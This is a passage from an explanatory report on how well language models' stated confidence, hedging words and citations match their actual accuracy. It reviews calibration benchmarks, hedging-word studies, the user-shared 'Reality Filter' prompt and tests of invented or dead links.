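| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
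| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated, although the two models' Brier scores are equal after rounding. The last column shows how Claude could match Gemini despite being less accurate. Without distinguishing between their answers, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and Claude 0.182. Stated confidence improved Gemini's score by 0.040 and Claude's by 0.079, about twice as much. The order of the two is still uncertain because their scores varied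 between runs by more than the difference between them. Which model is best calibrated also depends on the measure, since GPT-5 at its standard setting had the lowest ECE.

The random baseline is harder to beat than it sounds because a guesser who is wrong three times in four can score well by always stating 25 percent, while the results of a model that is right two thirds of the time are harder to predict. Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the baseline but clearly better than if it had stated its average accuracy for every answer, so its probabilities did help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell far short on both comparisons. It gave nearly all its answers a probability of either about 25 percent or between 80 and 100 percent, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions.

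The better models may owe some of their success to recognizing types of question. A model that states 25 percent for anything unknowable and 95 percent for any calculation will score well even if its stated probabilities don't distinguish its correct calculations from its wrong ones. On the unknowable questions, the strong models were underconfident. They stated about 25 percent but were right far more often than that, which suggests that the answer options contained clues.

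Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 scored better at standard or high reasoning effort than at low. Newer models didn't always score well, since Flash-Lite was among Google's newest in the test. The one human participant, a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105 and the best ECE, 0.053, but one person's results don't show how people in general would do.

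### The hard-easy effect

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. These averages combine overconfidence and underconfidence. Llama-3.1-8B stated 89 percent confidence on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test but got only 34 percent right. On reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test, OpenAI's o3 was right 98 percent of the time and stated 76 percent confidence. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, was underconfident on both the reading questions and a set of science questions.

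Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose that a set of questions has accuracy *a*, that the averages over all sets are *ā* for accuracy and *c̄* for confidence, and that confidence moves only a fraction *b* as far as accuracy. Confidence on the set is then

$$c=\bar c+b\,(a-\bar a)$$

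and overconfidence is

$$c-a=(\bar c-\bar a)-(1-b)(a-\bar a)$$

If *b* is less than 1, overconfidence grows as questions get harder and can turn into underconfidence as they get easier. When *b* = 1, the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same at every level of difficulty. A model with *b* = 0 states the same confidence for every question.

Different question sets also differ in subject and format, so comparing them doesn't isolate difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore built a test called LifeEval, in which the question stays the same and only the difficulty changes:

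1. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, such as a man who has lived to at least 25.
2. The model guesses the age at which the person will die.
3. The model states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, depending on the version of the question.
4. The researchers calculate the actual probability from US government life tables.

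For a guess *k* and a margin of *r* years, the actual probability for someone who has reached age *m* is

$$P=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i\,q_i$$

where *S* is the chance that the person survives from age *m* to age *i*, and *q* is the chance of dying at age *i* after reaching it. Each stated probability therefore has an exact figure to match, with no need to wait for deaths or to count right answers. The best possible guess also has a known chance of success, which gives a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or on the model's own mistakes.

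When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2 percent, but the actual probability was 9.6 percent. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5 percent and the actual probability was 92.0 percent. The stated probability rose by 46 percentage points while the actual probability rose by 82, so *b* was about 0.56. If the relationship between these two results were a straight line, the models would be overconfident when the actual probability was below about 66 percent and underconfident when it was higher.

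Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, did much better on this test than ordinary chat models. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty (roughly 1 − *b*), which averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, scored 0.996, so its confidence barely changed with the margin. The reasoning models also gave finer estimates, stating a multiple of 5 percent in 61 percent of their answers, compared with 91 percent for the chat models.

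Memory of the public life tables accounts for part of this advantage. A search of the models' written reasoning found clear use of specific table values in more than 70 percent of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in almost none from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two Claude models still had a lower ECE (0.040 and 0.063) than any chat model. The advantage did not hold on every task. In another set, the prompt presented answers as the model's own and asked how likely they were to be correct, although about half were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4's stated probability averaged 96 percent when 52 percent of the answers were true, the worst result of the 11 models.

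### When nearly every answer gets the same number

A model that always states very high confidence can pass a calibration test if the questions happen to be easy. In the results from Michael and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence averaged 98.0 percent on the law school puzzles and its accuracy was 96.5 percent, for an ECE of 0.01. On true-or-false trivia, its confidence averaged 99.4 percent and its accuracy was 84.9 percent, for an ECE of 0.15. Testing on the puzzles alone would have made the model look almost perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence was slightly higher on the trivia, where its accuracy was lower.

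Gemini's confidence on the trivia averaged 99.35 percent, which also leaves little room for useful differences between answers. With an average that high, fewer than 6.5 percent of its answers could have had a stated confidence below 90 percent. Since 15 percent of the answers were wrong, more than half of the wrong ones must have had a stated confidence of 90 percent or more.

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, measured this ceiling in seven small open models, again with a preregistered plan. He asked each model 524 trivia questions and simply requested its confidence as a percentage. On average, the models gave a confidence of 95 percent or more for 91.7 percent of their answers, and two models never went below 50 percent. Cacioli regards this as a failure of validity rather than of calibration because, as with the flat model's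 tags, mapping the labels to different probabilities cannot make them informative.

The stated numbers did carry some information about accuracy. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, although it depended on the few answers with confidence below the ceiling. The seven models' average confidence in a question also fell as the question got harder, with a correlation of 0.50, so pooling several models may recover some information that is too weak to use from any one model. When Cacioli asked for one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", instead of a number, the accuracy of five models fell below 5 percent, apparently because the instruction interfered with answering the question.

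Reasoning models can have the same habit, and Wang and colleagues, who found it in three of them, also derive its minimum cost. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, and *m* is the probability that the model states a number within δ of *p*, then

$$E[\text{Brier}]\ge p(1-p)+\delta^2(1-m)$$

Suppose an answer has a 40 percent chance of being right and the model never states less than 90 percent. Then δ is 0.5, *m* is zero, and the expected Brier score is at least 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. Stating 40 percent would give an expected score of 0.24. The penalty is large on hard questions and almost disappears on easy ones, so tests made up of easy questions don't reveal it.

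Not all of the largest models have this ceiling. In *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range from 0 to 100, and its answers were right more often when it gave higher numbers. Each model and prompt therefore needs to be checked for a ceiling, and counting the different values a model writes will usually reveal one.

### Questions at the edge of what models can do

The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, lists a calibration error beside most models' accuracy. This error is a root-mean-square version of ECE. Squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging makes large gaps count for more.

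In the May 2026 results for *Humanity's Last Exam*, the top model is right on 54.8 percent of the questions and has a calibration error of 39 points. The next two models have nearly equal accuracy, 46.5 and 46.4 percent, but their errors are 20 and 51 points. The model with the larger error, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would have had about the same error if it had stated 97 percent confidence after every answer. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 34 percent and an error of 46 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were also the two leading models on *ConfidenceBench*, where their expected calibration errors were below 0.09, or 9 points. The two benchmarks don't measure calibration error identically, but the difference in method is far too small to explain the gap.

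The way the organizers chose questions explains some of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. They accepted a question with an exact answer only if several leading models got it wrong. If a model states 90 percent confidence on 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, it is perfectly calibrated, but on a test made up of only the 100 it missed, it would appear 90 percent confident and never right. Most models now on the leaderboard are newer than those used for the filter, but they probably share some of the same mistakes. Errors in the answer key would also make models look overconfident. An investigation by the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30 percent of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's creators partly confirmed this.

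Calibration error has fallen since the test began, but rising accuracy alone could explain this. At first, models had calibration errors above 80 and accuracy below 10 percent. If a model always stated 94 percent confidence, its error would fall from 84 to 39 as its accuracy rose from 10 to 55 percent, even though its confidence would still be the same for right and wrong answers. Scale Labs publishes no measure of how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones that could rule this out. The newest entry, Sonnet 5.5, has an accuracy of 46.1 percent and no calibration error listed.

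Open mathematical problems are an even harder test, because nobody knows the answers when the model states its confidence. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. The model gave a probability for each, then worked on them for almost three weeks. The researchers excluded eight problems that had already been solved and five with faulty statements. The model's stated probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of the remaining 87, but it settled nine, with proofs or counterexamples checked in Lean.

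| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by stating 50 percent every time. But the AUROC was 0.71, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the ratings to decide what to try first but not to predict how many attempts would succeed. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible way of reducing a problem for a full proof.

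The ranking result rests on only nine successes, and fewer independent cases, since several came from the same argument. The selection also inflates the overconfidence, because a model that picks the problems it rates most highly will pick many that it overrates. These forecasts also came before an attempt, like the P(IK) estimates that Kadavath and colleagues studied, and a model may judge a finished answer better than one it has yet to find.

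### Doubt and stale knowledge in everyday answers

Most people don't ask chatbots for a percentage, so any warning has to come from the answer itself. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) reports on ten weeks in which Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed civic subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Fact-checkers scored the answers on factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether an answer communicates uncertainty, and timeliness includes whether it indicates that the chatbot's knowledge may be out of date.

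Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the sensitive subjects. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information, such as old policies or figures, as current. Several gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, without the caveat that would have made the answer correct.

Any label that a model bases on its training can become unreliable when facts change. If thousands of web pages repeated a government benefit rate before training ended, the model will give that rate with high confidence. The answer may have been correct then, but after the government changes the rate, the model will give the wrong answer with the same confidence. A benchmark with a fixed answer key doesn't detect this error because the key is also out of date.

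Asking a chatbot the same question every day also reveals overconfidence without an answer key. Suppose a chatbot gives one answer on 60 percent of days and an incompatible answer on the others, while the facts stay the same. It can be right on at most 60 percent of days, so if it sounds sure every day, it is overconfident. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases.

In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims that were circulating online and identified 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it asked about an AI-generated picture of an aircraft cabin window said the picture was real. Some chatbots gave corrected answers days later, often citing Full Fact's articles. A chatbot's accuracy on breaking news can therefore depend on whether someone has already published a correction, so a good label would express less confidence on the first day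 than on the fifth. Full Fact's work covers too few questions to show how often confident answers are right, but it shows kinds of error that multiple-choice tests miss.

### Why results differ, and a test that could settle the question

The choice of questions accounts for the largest disagreements, including the inverted confidence that Mason and Anand found on questions about invented facts. How a model is asked for its confidence also matters. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five phrases, and as a choice between answering and passing. The researchers had set 0.60 as the minimum correlation between formats for treating them as measures of the same thing, but the actual correlations were 0.13, 0.25 and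 −0.07.

In the choice format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above two thirds. In the number format, the models had stated 90 percent or more on 13,121 of 15,000 responses. They passed on 27 percent of those when given the choice, even though a 90 percent chance of being right would have made answering worthwhile.

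How well stated confidence matches accuracy can also depend on language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared seven models' stated confidence with the probabilities they assigned internally to their answers. On a multiple-choice knowledge test in African languages, the ECE was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for the internal probabilities. In English, the two errors were about equal. An English-only benchmark such as *ConfidenceBench* may therefore make stated confidence look more reliable than it is for many users.

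Studies also reach different conclusions because they use different scores. Ghosh and colleagues compared calibrated versions of two signals, stated confidence and agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions. Stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE), 0.037 against 0.070, but agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the models' average accuracy.

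A good test is whether answers labeled "90 percent" are right equally often on easy and hard questions. If a model gives nearly every answer that label, those answers will be right about as often as the model is overall, perhaps 95 percent of the time on an easy set and 50 percent on a hard one. If the label reflects the reliability of each answer, the model should use it less often on the harder set, and about 90 percent of the answers that get it should still be right.

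Testers would need to draw questions from real use instead of selecting ones that models get wrong, and to set the difficulty without reference to the tested model's answers, as LifeEval does. They should include facts that changed after training and ask for confidence in more than one format. They would also need many more questions than current tests have. Measuring the accuracy of answers labeled "90 percent" to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 independent answers with that label at each difficulty level, while *ConfidenceBench* has 200 questions in total.

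## Whether tags and hedging words keep a stable meaning

Chatbots mostly express doubt in words such as "likely" or "[Inference]", which don't specify how often the model is right when it uses them. A reader has to learn that from experience, and the experience is only useful if each word keeps roughly the same accuracy when the subject changes.

### The Reality Filter

Users of Reddit, LinkedIn and Substack share a set of instructions called the Reality Filter, to be pasted into ChatGPT's settings to stop it from making things up. The instructions tell the chatbot never to present inferred or speculative content as fact, and to start any unsupported sentence with [Inference], [Speculation] or [Unverified]. The chatbot must also label sentences with words like "prevent" or "guarantee" unless they have a source, and label the whole response if any part of it is unverified.

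A website called Mythos publishes a close variant, the Anti-Hallucination Protocol, and claims that it cuts false statements of fact by 94 percent and eliminates fake citations. The site doesn't explain how many questions these figures come from or who graded the answers. Even if the 94 percent figure is right, it doesn't show that the tags are accurate, because a chatbot can make fewer false claims just by saying less. *The Dangerous Fiction of the AI Reality Filter*, a critical blog post, grants only that the prompt works "sometimes", and it cites no test either. Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of the Reality Filter, so the label precision of its tags is unknown.

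Some of the rules would make the tags less informative even if the chatbot followed them perfectly. A chatbot that can't look anything up can't verify anything, so on a literal reading it should tag every sentence. Under the rule about whole responses, if each claim in a ten-claim answer independently has a 10 percent chance of being unverified, 65 percent of answers will get a label covering all ten, and the reader won't know which claim to check. The rule about particular words ties the label to phrasing instead of evidence. It requires a tag on "Vaccines prevent measles" if the chatbot gives no source, but it doesn't catch an invented treaty date, which contains none of the listed words.

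A basic test would ask one model the same few hundred questions with and without the tagging instructions, then grade every claim. The tags are useful if tagged sentences are wrong much more often than untagged ones, in law as well as in trivia. Researchers have run similar tests on hedging words.

### How often each word is right

Liu and colleagues, who defined marker confidence as the accuracy of the answers that contain a given hedging word, tested whether that accuracy carries over to new questions. They used seven models and seven sets of questions, which covered common knowledge, arithmetic, medicine, law and a mixture of school and university subjects. The prompt told the model to include one hedging word or phrase of its own choice in every answer. The test then had three steps:

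1. The model answers a training set, and the researchers calculate how often it is right with each word.
2. The model answers a test set. The researchers treat the word in each answer as a stated confidence equal to the accuracy from step 1.
3. They calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), once with both sets from the same source and once with sets from different sources.

For comparison, they also asked the models to state their confidence as a number.

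| Model | ECE of words, same question set | ECE of words, different question set | ECE of the model's own numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

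The average error more than doubles when each word's accuracy is estimated from a different set of questions. Within one set, the words look better than the models' own numbers, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers graded thousands of answers to measure each word's accuracy and did not use those grades to correct the numbers. Even so, GPT-4o's uncorrected numbers had a slightly lower error than its words.

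Liu and colleagues also measured how much a word's accuracy varies, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For the same word in different question sets, it averaged 23 percent. A word that is right 70 percent of the time on average would typically be about 16 points higher or lower on a given set. For different words in the same set, the coefficient averaged 20 percent. Some of this variation is chance, because they included words that occurred as few as ten times. Among words that occurred at least 100 times, the variation between sets barely changed, at 24 percent, but the variation between words fell to 12 percent. For these common words, accuracy therefore depends more on the subject than on which word the model chose.

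The order of the words, ranked by accuracy, wasn't stable either. The average rank correlation between question sets was 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The order can change with difficulty even within one subject. Between an easy and a hard set of mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.38 for one model and 0.26 for another. But a word's accuracy closely followed the model's overall accuracy on each set, with a correlation of 0.76. The chance that an answer about law marked "likely" is right therefore mostly reflects how good the model is at law.

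Liu and colleagues are too harsh in faulting the models because almost no word they used had an accuracy below 10 percent, measured across the answers given with that word. All the questions were yes-or-no or multiple choice, and a model that assigned its yes-or-no answer a 10 percent chance of being right would give the other answer.

### What a reader loses

Suppose a model is right on 85 percent of the trivia claims it marks "likely", but on only 55 percent of the legal ones. A reader who has used the model for trivia takes "likely" to mean 85 percent, then starts asking about law. If checking a claim takes 10 minutes and relying on a wrong one wastes an hour, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10 in 60, or about 17 percent.

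On trivia, the reader is right not to check, because errors lose them an average of 9 minutes per claim, less than checking would take. On law, not checking loses them 27 minutes per claim. Over 100 legal claims, the reader expects 15 errors but gets 45, and loses about 28 hours more than if they had checked everything. Their Brier score is 0.55 × 0.15² + 0.45 × 0.85², or 0.34. Ignoring the label and giving each claim a 50% probability of being true would earn the better score of 0.25.

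The labels may also lead a reader to check the more reliable claims. Suppose trivia claims marked "possibly" are right 70 percent of the time and legal claims marked "likely" are right 55 percent of the time. If a long answer contains 20 of each, a reader with time for 20 checks will probably check the trivia claims, which contain about 6 errors, and leave the legal claims, which contain about 9.

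A separate key for each subject would solve this, but each takes work to make. Someone would have to grade about 95 legal answers containing "likely" to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, how often such answers are correct. They would have to repeat this for every other word and subject, and again for each new model.

### Whether words track the model's own confidence

A model might use words consistently to express how sure it is, even if it is often wrong in some subjects. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this weaker requirement on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by having it answer the same question 20 more times and having another model judge whether each new answer contradicted the sentence.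 If 4 of the 20 did and the rest agreed with it, the internal confidence was 0.8. They defined a hedging word's value as the average internal confidence of the sentences that contain it.

Within a set of questions, a word's value differed from the internal confidence of individual sentences by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When the value came from a different set, the difference was 0.12 to 0.29. Results for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, show how far the same word can move:

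| Word | Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | School science (SciQ) | Spotting false answers (HaluEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Likely | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Presumably | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Might | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

Qwen was much more confident when it wrote "possibly" about school science than when it wrote "likely" about obscure facts. On the obscure facts, it was slightly more confident with "might" than with "likely". The words did mark clearly different levels of confidence on HaluEval, so the model can use them this way, but it doesn't on every task.

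Liu and Cohan found that most models ranked their words in a fairly similar order from one set to another, with a median rank correlation of 0.77, compared with an average of 0.21 in the earlier study. But their instructions let models leave a sentence unhedged, and they counted the absence of a hedge as one of the words. When they removed it, the median fell to 0.39, and Gemini 3 Flash's correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.03. The earlier study's prompt asked for a hedge in every answer, which probably explains much of the difference. Whether a model hedges at all is therefore a more dependable sign than which word it picks. One exception is GPT-5 on school science, where unhedged sentences had an average internal confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.81 for "most likely".

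A word's value can also be stable because all the words mean nearly the same thing. The values of Gemini 3.1 Pro's words changed little between sets, with a coefficient of variation of 11 percent. But the values of different words within a set varied by only 8 percent, so a reader would learn little from which word the model chose.

The measure of internal confidence may overstate the confidence behind weak hedges. Qwen wrote, "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia," and this sentence got a confidence of 1.00, probably because it claims so little that the other answers didn't contradict it. If this happens often, hedging words may look less distinct than they are.

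Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt that told four of the models they had excellent awareness of their own confidence. The words became less distinct in all four. This counts against the assumption behind the Reality Filter that a model will sort its claims well if someone firmly tells it to.

### Fitting a value to each word

Researchers can also accept that a model uses words in its own way and work out what those words mean. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, first compiled the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings for each. When applied to the wording of the models' answers, these human values distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school arithmetic, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that its wording tended to be slightly more confident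 for wrong answers than for right ones.

They then built a method called VOCAL, which finds the values that best predict a model's right and wrong answers. If *c* is the average value of the hedging words in an answer and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the method chooses values that minimize the average of

$$-y\log c-(1-y)\log(1-c)$$

VOCAL adds a penalty that pulls similar expressions toward the same value, to get usable values for rare expressions. By default, it measures similarity by shared three-character strings (3-grams), apparently without regard to meaning. This is risky because "likely" and "unlikely" share most of their letters.

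The fitted values raised GPT-4o's AUROC on arithmetic from 0.41 to about 0.60. Values fitted to one model also worked fairly well for other models answering the same school science questions, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72, so models seem to hedge in somewhat similar ways.

Duan and colleagues report that "very likely" has a value of 0.355 for GPT-4o on school science, compared with 0.853 for people. The lower figure doesn't establish that GPT-4o is right 35.5 percent of the time when it writes "very likely". The same list gives "likely" a value of exactly 0 and "absolutely certain" exactly 1, and three other expressions share the value 0.839. This suggests that the researchers rescaled the values or had few examples of some expressions. The results are better evidence that human meanings are a poor guide to a model's hedges than they are of how reliable any one hedge is.

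### Models and standard estimative terms

Language models give hedging words roughly their conventional meanings. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human interpretations of some estimative words but not others, and that models' interpretations diverged further in Chinese contexts. Newer models match people more closely. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions conveys, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

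The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but tended to give higher probabilities than people for all except "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent and people at about 37. Sherman Kent wanted to keep this word free of any odds, and people disagree about it more than about any other common term. If a model uses "unlikely" for higher probabilities than its readers do, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" may be too reassured.

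Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used words for likelihood consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The first two differences are smaller than the width of most ranges in the official likelihood tables. Four smaller models, including GPT-5.4 nano, had average errors above 25 points, which is the average error from always answering 50.

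A leading model could therefore follow a published table of terms quite well. But this test covers only the meanings of words, not whether the model is right. A fixed vocabulary can remove confusion over those meanings, but a label will be no more accurate than the probability behind it. If a model has a 55 percent chance of being right about a legal question but estimates 85 percent, the table will lead it to choose "very likely", and a reader who understands the term correctly will still be misled.

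### Making the claim vaguer

A model can also express doubt by saying something less specific. If it isn't sure that an event took place in 2019, it can say "in the late 2010s" and leave out the hedge. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, turned this habit into a procedure with a statistical guarantee:

1. A model answers the same question 100 times.
2. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. The largest group supplies the starting answer.
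3. The second model adds other groups in order of similarity, which produces larger and larger sets. For the date of Brexit, a set that starts with "2020" would take in "2019" before "2016", even if "2016" was more common.
4. For each set, the second model writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and no answer outside it.
5. The researchers use questions with known answers to find λ, the number of the 100 answers that a set must cover for its claims to be accurate enough.

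If *R*(λ) is the error rate of the claims at that setting, ε is the error rate the user will accept and α is a small allowance for unlucky calibration questions, the guarantee is

$$P\bigl(R(\lambda)\le\varepsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The researchers tested the procedure on SimpleQA, whose questions are so obscure that GPT-4o answers only 38.2 percent correctly, and on 4,289 questions people had typed into Google. Accuracy on new questions met the guaranteed level on both sets. On SimpleQA it was only slightly above that level, so the claims were not much vaguer than they had to be. When the researchers instead just told the model to be less specific, it tended to replace names with "someone", and its accuracy didn't match the target.

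Jiang and colleagues also report that their method makes a small model more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. The comparison is unfair because a vague claim is easier to get right than a precise one. Vagueness can also make a claim useless. A version of the system trained to rewrite single claims kept "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" at its lowest confidence setting and shortened the date to "1994" at the next. At a higher setting, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

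The guarantee covers the average over questions like those used for calibration, so reliability can still vary by subject. If half of these questions are trivia and half are law, claims that are right 97 percent of the time on trivia and 73 percent on law meet a target of 85 percent. A reader who asks only about law gets claims that are right 73 percent of the time. The method has an advantage over hedging words, since the reader needs no key to understand "in 1994".

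### Tagging each claim in a long answer

Both marker studies used short answers, often a single sentence, and left longer ones to future work. Long answers are harder to label because errors accumulate and claims depend on one another. If an answer contains 20 claims marked "likely" and each has an 85 percent chance of being right, about three will be wrong. If the errors are independent, there is only a 4 percent chance that the answer will contain no errors.

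Jiang and colleagues split computer-written biographies into single claims and had the trained rewriter adjust each one to a requested level of certainty, from "guess" to "certain". The share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose with the requested level, although the training data included no biographies. The same model without this training didn't reliably follow the requested levels. The method had modest success in carrying the labels over to a new kind of text, but the researchers hadn't calibrated it on biographies, so its formal guarantee doesn't apply to them. It keeps every claim in some form, whereas an earlier method deletes uncertain ones.

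Readers of a long answer also respond to its overall tone, which can outweigh individual hedges. Ghafouri and colleagues had GPT-4 judge political statements from a fact-checking site and explain its verdicts. They found only a weak relationship between how assertive the explanations sounded and the model's internal certainty. Explanations of uncertain verdicts were far too assertive. In an explanation like this, the tone of the surrounding sentences could outweigh a single "[Inference]" tag.

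A test of claim-by-claim tags would have to grade each claim separately and record which claims depend on others. In the boiler example, a wrong warranty term will usually produce two errors, one tagged "assumed" and one tagged "inferred". The precision of "inferred" will depend partly on how often the model builds on bad assumptions, and that rate can vary between subjects even if it reasons equally well in all of them.

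## Whether a citation shows that a claim is supported

Most readers take a citation to mean that they could follow the link and find the claim confirmed there. A citation can mislead them if the source doesn't exist, if the model never opened it, if the page doesn't support the claim, or if the model wrote the claim from memory and then attached a page that seemed to match. Researchers have tested for each of these failures, mostly in chatbots with web search and in deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with links.

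### Whether the source exists and whether the model opened it

A program can test whether a link works, so the easiest thing to check about a citation is that its source exists. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten commercial systems from 2025 had cited in answers to research questions. They counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a web archive, had no copy of the page, and otherwise assumed the page had gone offline. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent of links were dead and 3 to 13 percent appeared to be invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rates of both.

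Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented links lower bounds, but gaps in the archive can inflate them, because a real page that nobody archived counts as invented once it goes offline. The rates also vary by subject. In a second test, 4.0 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on mathematics were dead, compared with 17.4 percent on healthcare.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a short program for testing links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also classes 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, which is inconsistent with the 0.6 percent reported as dead, so the remaining error may be larger. The program could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the final links, partly because some sites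 have paywalls or block automated visitors. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, used the program but kept proposing links that the program had flagged.

Links in AI answers work more often than they did in early 2025. In March of that year, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. The tools got more than 60 percent of the queries wrong, and over half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken links. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as research agents and found that at least 94 percent of the links from each of the 11 commercial models worked.

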